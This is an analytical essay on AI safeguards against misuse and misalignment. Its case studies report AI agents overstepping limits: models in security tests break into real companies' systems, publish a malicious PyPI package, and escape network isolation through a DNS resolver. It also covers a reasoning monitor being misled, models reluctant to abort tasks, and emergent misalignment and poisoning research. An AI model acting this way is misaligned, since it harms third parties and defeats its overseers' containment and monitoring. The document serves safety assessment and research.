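Refusal training works against a malicious user until the user finds a jailbreak or gets hold of the weights. It does little against a misaligned system, which acts without being asked and so has no request to refuse.

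Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Whether they help against misalignment depends on what they screen for. A classifier that looks for instructions on growing a pathogen won't flag a model quietly weakening a safety test, but one that looks for hacking can flag an attack whether a user requested it or the model started it on its own, because the commands are much the same.

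User vetting protects only against misuse. Developers often use it to decide which users to exempt from another safeguard. Anthropic, for example, says it manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons.

Security for model weights keeps thieves out, and Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority. A misaligned model is already inside the company, and may have a staff member's credentials. Good security makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, but doesn't stop it from doing harm where it is.

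Limits on an agent's access are among the best protections against a misaligned agent, and they also contain an agent that an attacker has hijacked through a planted message. But they don't stop a criminal who runs the agent on his own computer and gives it whatever permissions he likes.

Logging and review work more similarly for misuse and misalignment, as Ngo's pairing of technical problems suggests. The main difference is how a developer can use the results. It can safely train a model to refuse more of the requests that reviewers have flagged. But Shah and colleagues warn that if it punishes the model for behaviour that a monitor has flagged, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its training environments in August 2026, it modified the classifier so as not to encourage the model to evade it.

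Alignment training is meant to address the cause of misalignment, but the good behaviour it produces may not carry over to new settings. The training can also increase or reduce misuse.

The last safeguard is making the outside world harder to attack, which Shah and colleagues call societal readiness. Their example is using AI to quickly patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. A patched server is harder to break into, whether the attacker is a criminal or a rogue AI agent. Patching also protects against attackers who use another company's model, which a single developer's internal safeguards cannot do.

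The judgements in this table are rough, and all of them depend on how well the developer carries the safeguard out.

| Safeguard | Against a malicious user | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong until the user finds a jailbreak or retrains stolen weights | Weak, because nobody asks for the harm |
| Input and output classifiers | Strong in the areas they cover | Useful for acts that look alike, such as hacking; weak against subtle sabotage |
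| User vetting | Strong, if the developer can tell who is dangerous | None directly |
| Security of model weights | Strong against thieves | Hinders escape, but not harm from inside |
| Limits on an agent's access | Helps with hijacked agents and malicious staff, but not with an attacker's own computers | Strong, if the limits hold |
| Logging and review | Finds suspicious people, sometimes after they have what they wanted | Finds suspicious actions, unless the system hides them or explains them away |
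| Alignment training | Mixed | Aims at the cause, but may not carry over |
| Hardening the outside world | Helps, whichever model the attacker uses | Helps, whichever developer's model it is |

Hacking is the best real case for checking these judgements, because in 2026 the same skill did harm from both sources.

### Attacks that people launched

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

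A developer that vets its users carefully cannot stop a criminal from using another company's open model. Vetting is also less effective when access is resold, because the person using the model is not the one the developer approved. The developer can still look for suspicious activity on the account and shut it down.

Developers do catch some of these people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, and where appropriate shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. Intelligence about a criminal group is useful to other developers because the group may try their models next. A flaw in one company's model won't move to a competitor's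 model in this way, although the competitor might use the training methods that produced it.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. No user intended harm. Anthropic had told each model that it had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests. The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

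Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, and Anthropic found the fourth in a later search:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
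- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the target was real, it stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

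Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic instead judged that the models' behaviour reflected the two tendencies described earlier, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness, and that both were forms of misalignment.

The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

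Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. This differs from a system that plots against its developer, but it still fits the definition of misalignment because the models used means nobody intended. An assessor should not look only for hidden goals, because the harm to the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered would have been much the same if the model had been malicious.

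Newer models seem better but not safe. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### What would have stopped each

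In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Restricting such a model is a sensible response to criminals, because ordinary criminals have to use something weaker while the restriction lasts.

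Vetting does nothing about a reckless agent. Any vetting scheme would have approved Anthropic and Irregular, which set up the tests that went wrong. Vetting can even lead to weaker safeguards. Partners with access to the later Claude Mythos 5 also run it without the usual cyber safeguards, because defenders need a model that will work on attacks. On 31 August Anthropic said that it was preparing safety practices for these partners. An approved security team could therefore have honest staff and a legitimate purpose but still run an agent that gets into somebody else's network.

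Cutting off the internet has the opposite effect. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended. But isolation would not have hindered the criminals the National Cyber Security Centre described, because they were not working inside a developer's test environment. Isolation also rules out some useful tests. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Most customers also want agents that can use the internet.

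Clearer instructions are a simpler remedy for recklessness. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in scope, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. Partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when researchers added signs to its record that the attack was unauthorised. None of this would stop a criminal, who writes the instructions and can declare any target in scope.

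Anthropic found that one misuse safeguard, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model for general customers, would have blocked all three of the main incidents involving the agents. The classifiers were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. They respond to hacking whatever the motive. This supports the source-neutral view, at least for hacking, and suggests that Shah and colleagues' account separates misuse from misalignment a little too sharply.

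A monitor that read the models' reasoning did worse. It would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. An assessor therefore can't assume that layers of protection fail independently. Suppose a model's own judgement prevents nine in ten harmful acts, and a monitor on its own would catch nine in ten. One act in 100 gets through if the two fail independently, but one in ten does if whatever misleads the model always misleads the monitor. A criminal could exploit the same weakness by telling the model that a real target is part of an exercise, but a misaligned model can produce the misleading argument without anyone trying to deceive the monitor.

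#### Patching

Patching helps against both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving defenders advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses while they may still have a temporary advantage. It cites both malicious actors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. In many cases, the weaknesses that matter most are basic. Anthropic's models got in through weaknesses such as weak passwords and pages that required no login, which fits the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, and no one had to establish whether a person or an AI had uploaded it.

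However, most of the benefit of patching can come from the last fixes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has four flaws, each of which would let an attacker in, and that the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one.

| Flaws left | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 4 | 94% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 0% |

Fixing half of the flaws reduces the risk by only a fifth, and fixing the last one reduces it more than fixing the first three together. This applies equally to human attackers and AI agents, though an agent that can run for thirty hours may find more of the remaining flaws.

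It is also a reason to measure Project Glasswing by the flaws people fix rather than the flaws the model finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical count by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were fixed. Restricting the model gives maintainers more time, so vetting and patching work well together against criminals, but a reckless agent could also exploit the flaws that remain.

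### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's response to its own incidents shows that a developer may have to devote considerable time and computing power to safeguards that do almost nothing about misuse. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation, designed so that breaking one part would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

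The changes were not enough to prevent an incident on 20 September, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. An agent being tested on information search was not supposed to have internet access. But it could still reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns a website's name into a numerical address, and it found a way to send queries through the resolver to a public chatbot. This was far from a catastrophe, but OpenAI had spent weeks closing off exactly this kind of route, and the agent got through while trying to do its task.

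OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the problem. The suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, described moving training and testing into offline environments and having the company's strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found further weaknesses, including new paths to the internet.

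Using models as attackers makes sense, since they may be better at it than most people. But a misaligned model might have a reason not to report the best way past the safeguards, so its failure to find more weaknesses is weaker evidence when the safeguards have to contain that same model. Assessors of misuse rarely have to consider this problem, because a human tester who breaks through a filter has every reason to report it. The developer can reduce the problem by having different models, and people, look for weaknesses as well.

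By November OpenAI could also halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This would help in the earlier case where copies of one model make a hundred attempts within an hour, but only if someone or something notices the first attempts quickly enough to give the order.

Hardly any of this protects the public from a criminal with a released model. OpenAI handles that danger separately. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and treated protection against cyber abuse under one heading and alignment and monitoring under another. OpenAI's November account makes the same division by stage. OpenAI contains a model during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely when staff begin to use it, and addresses misuse when the public gets access.

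An assessor who credited OpenAI with "stronger safeguards" after October would be right about misalignment during training, but would have no reason to lower an estimate of the harm criminals could do with models OpenAI had already released.

### Biological classifiers that did not run

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company had run 133 million contractor chats without its classifiers against biological weapons. This was a failure of protection against misuse and almost nothing else. The classifiers are designed to detect a person getting help with a weapon. They would not flag a model that tampered with a safety test or left a backdoor in some code, so their absence did not weaken Anthropic's argument about sabotage. Better isolation would not have made up for the missing classifiers, because a contractor who wanted dangerous advice only had to read the answer.

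Reviewing chat logs could limit the damage to some extent. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need weeks of questions, so reviewers who read the chats within a few days might catch such a person partway through. Reviewers who read them months later could find out who had asked but could not take back the advice. An expert missing one step might need only a single conversation. Review after the fact is more useful against an agent that needs many attempts, as long as each attempt does little harm by itself.

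Since Anthropic left one safeguard off for months, it may have left off others, including some that guard against misalignment. The accidental internet access in its tests is a reason to take that possibility seriously. One team could therefore usefully check whether every safeguard is running wherever it should be. This doesn't justify a single estimate of the damage, because the missing classifiers and the open internet connection exposed the world to different dangers.

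### How much of the work is shared

Someone who favours source-neutral assessment can reply that most of the effort may go into security and logging, which guard against both misuse and misalignment. For example, security controls are the only safeguard that OpenAI requires at the High threshold in all three of its tracked areas.

Anthropic's account of its own security work supports the reply. The company says it now has to worry both about its models hacking their way out and about attackers turning its models, or other companies' models, against its systems. It responded to both with the same measures. For example, it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy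 and paused most new product features while they worked, so a separate effort for each source of harm would duplicate a lot of work.

In the July incident, OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A research network secured against such agents should also be harder for a human intruder to break into.

Shared safeguards can greatly reduce the formula's total. In the first section's example, misuse and misalignment each contributed 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. A measure that halved the chance of success for both would cut the total from 0.02 to 0.01, the same reduction as keeping out every malicious user. But if the measure halved the misalignment figure and cut misuse by only a tenth, the total would be 0.014. An assessor has to look at each source to find out which case is closer to the truth.

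The reply is therefore right about effort but less convincing about risk. Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, which happened in an outside company's environment where the internet connection had been left open. More internal security would not have switched on the missing biological classifiers either. Both of Anthropic's failures were in safeguards that misuse and misalignment don't share. Those safeguards may take little effort compared with securing a whole company, but their failure could still lead to a catastrophe.

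Detecting misuse and detecting misalignment require different searches, even of the same logs. Suppose that a model does something suspicious in one session out of 1,000, and that each of 100,000 customers has ten sessions a week. A reviewer who checked one customer's sessions for a week would have about a 1% chance of seeing anything suspicious, and would probably dismiss anything they did see as a fluke. A reviewer who searched all the customers' sessions together would find about 1,000 cases. But a person who asks fifty worrying questions in a row would barely change the average across a million sessions, and would be much easier to spot in their own record.

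A developer can build one system to collect the records, protect them and make sure none are missing, and an assessor can check that system once. The assessor must then separately assess whether searches of those records would find a dangerous person and whether they would find a dangerous model.

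## Whether reducing one risk raises the other

In the examples so far, a developer could change one risk at a time. Vetting users, for instance, lowered the misuse figure without changing the misalignment figure. Training can affect both risks, because it changes the behavior of the model that malicious users and misaligned systems both rely on.

In the first section's example, misuse and misalignment each contributed 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. Suppose the developer trains the model to follow people's wishes more closely. The model makes half as many harmful attempts of its own, but malicious users find it more useful and succeed 1.5 times as often. Misalignment risk falls to 0.005, misuse risk rises to 0.015, and the total stays at 0.02. An assessor who published only the total would report no change, even though vetting that removes nine-tenths of the misuse risk would now prevent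 0.0135 expected catastrophes a year, up from 0.009 before the training.

### Dangers on both sides

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether aligning AI would simply replace one catastrophe with another. They use "AGI" for a system that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work and call it aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

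The usual argument that a misaligned AGI might take over is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. One objection is that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, or than working on the goal directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could seize power with little effort, and that a goal with no limits in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, would benefit from ever more resources. Another objection is that training may produce a bundle of habits instead of one coherent goal. They reply that an AGI could surely plan, and would therefore recognise how useful power is. They consider the argument credible but not established, and concede that a misaligned system might pose less risk if it ran on habits or had a limited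 goal, such as having fun tonight.

An aligned AGI is dangerous for a different reason, which they take from Simon Friederich's 2023 work. If it does whatever its operators want, a small group with a near-monopoly on it would have far more power than any existing technology provides. Friederich thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse that power eventually. The danger would also last because an aligned system remains available to each new person who gains control of it, whereas misalignment should become less of a threat once people know how to align such systems.

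The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes how people might use perfectly aligned systems to fight more destructive wars, build a stable totalitarian state, or spread cheap weapons that leave society permanently open to attack by small groups. It describes war as perhaps the most worrying of these. It also notes that efforts to prevent misalignment could raise the risk of misuse more directly, by producing tools for surveillance and control. For example, a company that learns to read an AI's hidden intentions might also find it easier to build an AI informer that reports faithfully on its users.

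### Why the dilemma is not strict

Friederich's argument depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it serves one group, everyone outside the group is at risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system aligned with everybody whose interests matter morally would leave nobody outside. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not so obedient that a dictator could rely on it. A partly aligned system could also be reliable enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still be a takeover risk.

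They therefore think the tradeoff depends on context, and that researchers have to study particular techniques to find out how large it is. Other things being equal, more alignment would lower takeover risk and raise misuse risk, but other things may not be equal.

Alignment can also be static, where a system keeps to the goals people have now, or dynamic, where it adapts as those goals change. If a government trains a system to help run a fair election and then decides to cancel the election, a dynamically aligned system would help cancel it, while a statically aligned one would keep preparing for the vote. Static alignment makes long-term plans for misuse harder to carry out, but the system may also ignore people who change their minds for good reasons, and it can become misaligned as the world changes.

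### Three kinds of alignment work

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at what researchers actually do.

| Technique | How it works | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | People or an AI compare a model's answers, and training favours the preferred kind | Makes the model more helpful to everyone, though it can also teach refusals |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal pattern for a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it | Gives fine control to anyone with access to the model's internals |
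| Robustness research | Researchers try to keep behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route to misuse, and could make jailbreaks harder |

Feedback training and representation engineering can serve any aim. A designer who can make a model more honest by adjusting its internal activity can also make it less honest that way. "Constitutional AI", which introduced one form of feedback training, acknowledges that the method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Who can exploit a technique depends on their access to the model. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, but feedback training requires at least the ability to fine-tune the model, and representation engineering requires access to its internals. Someone who steals the model's weights can use all three techniques.

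Robustness looks better because it stabilises whatever behaviour a model already has. But a perfectly robust model would be hard to redirect if the developer chose its goals badly.

They conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worthwhile despite this risk. They want alignment researchers to explain how others could misuse their techniques, and safety evaluations to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, as well as by its users. They also favour measures that should reduce both risks, such as weaker competitive pressure between developers, outside assessment before deployment and clear liability for harm. Releasing a model's weights is harder to judge. It lets more people misuse the model and makes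 aligned deployment harder to ensure, but it also helps independent safety researchers and makes power less concentrated.

### From a usable system to a misused one

The central step in the argument is that catastrophic misuse requires a predictable, useful system, and that alignment techniques supply one. This is true, in that a terrorist would get little from a model that gave irrelevant answers to questions about virology. But nobody would pay for a useless model, so developers mostly have to decide what further alignment to give a model that is already useful. Some of that further work teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

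Whether refusals make up for the added usefulness depends on how well they work. Suppose an attacker using an unreliable model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and making the model reliable raises this to once in 1,000. Refusals must then stop 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded to bring the rate back to where it started. If they stop 95%, the rate falls to one in 20,000, half the original. If they stop only 80%, it is one in 5,000, double the original. Someone who steals the model and retrains it to remove its refusals gets the full tenfold increase.

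Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that refusals will be good enough. When they wrote, developers had not eliminated jailbreaks, and a tiny amount of extra training could undo a model's safety training. Classifiers and vetting can make up for some of these weaknesses, but they don't protect against someone who steals the model or against the company that developed it.

If an AGI had the goal of resisting misuse, its superior abilities should usually let it succeed. But if thieves can't repurpose a system, its developer may not be able to correct it either. AI safety researchers call the willingness to accept correction corrigibility, and many regard it as a basic protection against misalignment. Corrigibility also leaves the system open to misuse by anyone who gains the authority to correct it. Similarly, making a system less of an independent agent reduces the risk from misalignment but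 removes the possibility that the system itself will resist a malicious user.

### Obedience as a design choice

Developers have to settle this when they decide how a model should respond to instructions. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has put faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, and an instruction is usually the clearest sign of that. But they must also stay within firm limits that OpenAI sets and remain subject to human oversight.

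In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, OpenAI's approach combines dynamic alignment with some static limits. The model follows people's wishes as they change, which makes it easier to correct, and the limits are supposed to hold whatever a user wants. If they hold, OpenAI can reduce the risk of misalignment without an equal increase in the risk of misuse by its customers.

The limits offer much less protection against people who can change them. A company leader could rewrite them, someone who stole the model could train them away, and an insider could give the model a secret loyalty that the published document doesn't mention. So the same design could carry a low risk of misuse by the public and a higher risk of misuse by a few powerful people. An assessor who looked only at how often the model refuses requests from the public would miss this.

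### When bad behaviour spreads

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the two risks can rise together, as well as move in opposite directions as the tradeoff argument predicts. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

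*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

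The rates vary a great deal:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers between 1.75% and 5.25% of the time in six versions trained on insecure code, against 0% for the untouched model. The uncertainty ranges for four of the six reach down to zero.
- Turner and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, reached 40% with a model of only 14 billion parameters.
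- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in four families of models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. Alignment scores fell after the insecure training in all four.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that is broad but varies from one test question to the next.

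Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including nasty ones. Training it on bad answers strengthens a nasty character that would give such answers, along with that character's other habits. The researchers found an internal feature that they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The same feature was strongly active during jailbreaks in which a user asks the model to play a character. This is some of the best evidence that misuse and misalignment are connected, since a user's trick and a bad training set seem to work partly through the same feature.

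A person can also cause misalignment deliberately. Wang and colleagues warn that someone might use a company's fine-tuning service to train a model on data that looks innocent but is subtly wrong. In their experiments, misalignment became visible only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, although the toxic persona became more active at 5%. Anthropic was less worried about a related danger, in which a model subtly poisons its successor's training data, because it expected ordinary clean data to overpower the effect.

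Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt included a code template. An auditor who tests a repaired model only with ordinary questions could therefore conclude that both risks had fallen when neither had fallen by much.

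### Helping with harm without becoming misaligned

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for a general connection between the two risks than it may seem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful. It may recommend a bank robbery to someone who only wanted money but decline to help a user who asks for a weapon. Some narrow kinds of bad training also cause little misalignment beyond the behavior they train. Zvi Mowshowitz reports no sign of general emergent misalignment in the Claude Opus 4.8 snapshot that Anthropic had trained to seek reward.

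The opposite case is a model that readily helps people cause harm but doesn't otherwise misbehave. In February 2026 Anthropic published short alignment audits of two such models. In these audits, one AI system set up test situations and another scored the results.

One was Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often, but its scores for deception and sabotage changed little or not at all. The other was a reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus, which refused almost nothing, even when its instructions told it to refuse. Its scores for deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of other recent Claude models.

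Some of the smaller findings are less reassuring. The reduced-refusal model was much more lenient when grading other models that had cooperated with harmful requests, so its standard for acceptable behaviour seems to have changed as well as its willingness to answer. It was also significantly more cooperative when its instructions said it had already copied its own weights out of the company. A person wrote those instructions, so the model was in a sense being obedient, but people who worry about misalignment want a model to refuse in exactly this situation.

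The audits are fairly good evidence that a developer can increase a model's willingness to help with misuse without a similar increase in sabotage, but they don't show that this always holds. Anthropic gave no figures for the changes, relied on behavioural tests alone, and used models that it had first trained to behave well and then only lightly retrained. Both models also remarked less often that they were being tested, though Anthropic thought they probably still recognised tests about as often as before.

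OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model without safety training can become more misaligned in later training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. When the researchers trained it on examples of bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. But when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. A model that rarely refuses may therefore behave reasonably well at first and still be more likely to become misaligned in later training.

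Ordinary released models can also score differently on the two risks. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic still rated the risk of sabotage by the models as very low.

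### Two estimates with a shared cause

The evidence doesn't support a single rule for how one risk changes with the other. Training a model to refuse less mainly raises misuse risk. Training it on harmful answers can raise misalignment risk, and possibly misuse risk too. Making it more obedient may lower misalignment risk while raising misuse risk. An assessor who inferred one risk from the other would often be wrong, sometimes even about whether it rose or fell.

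This is a good reason not to merge the two estimates, but also a reason not to produce them in isolation. For example, suppose a training run has a 90% chance of going well. If it does, misuse and misalignment each cause 0.005 expected catastrophes a year, and if it goes badly, each causes 0.055. The average for each is 0.01, as before.

| Combined risk, in expected catastrophes a year | Chance if both go wrong together | Chance if each goes wrong independently |
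|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.11 | 10% | 1% |

The expected total is 0.02 in both columns, but a developer that refuses to accept a risk above 0.1 has a 10% chance of exceeding its limit in one case and a 1% chance in the other. Two teams working separately could both get their own figures right and still miss this difference.

Ratings can also change together for unrelated reasons, so matching changes do not show that one risk drives the other. For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026 because of its cybersecurity incidents, while The Next Web attributes the correction of a February rating to the missing biological filters on contractors' chats.

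Developers should estimate both risks again whenever training changes the model, even if they meant to change only one. Anthropic's February report partly meets this standard. It says that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment, and that Anthropic expects to repeat at least part of its alignment audit for nearly every new model in broad use. The main exception is for updates that use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and that Anthropic has good reason to think won't substantially change the relevant behaviour. Misuse tests need a similar rule with its own exceptions, because an update could remove many of a model's refusals without making it more likely to sabotage anything.
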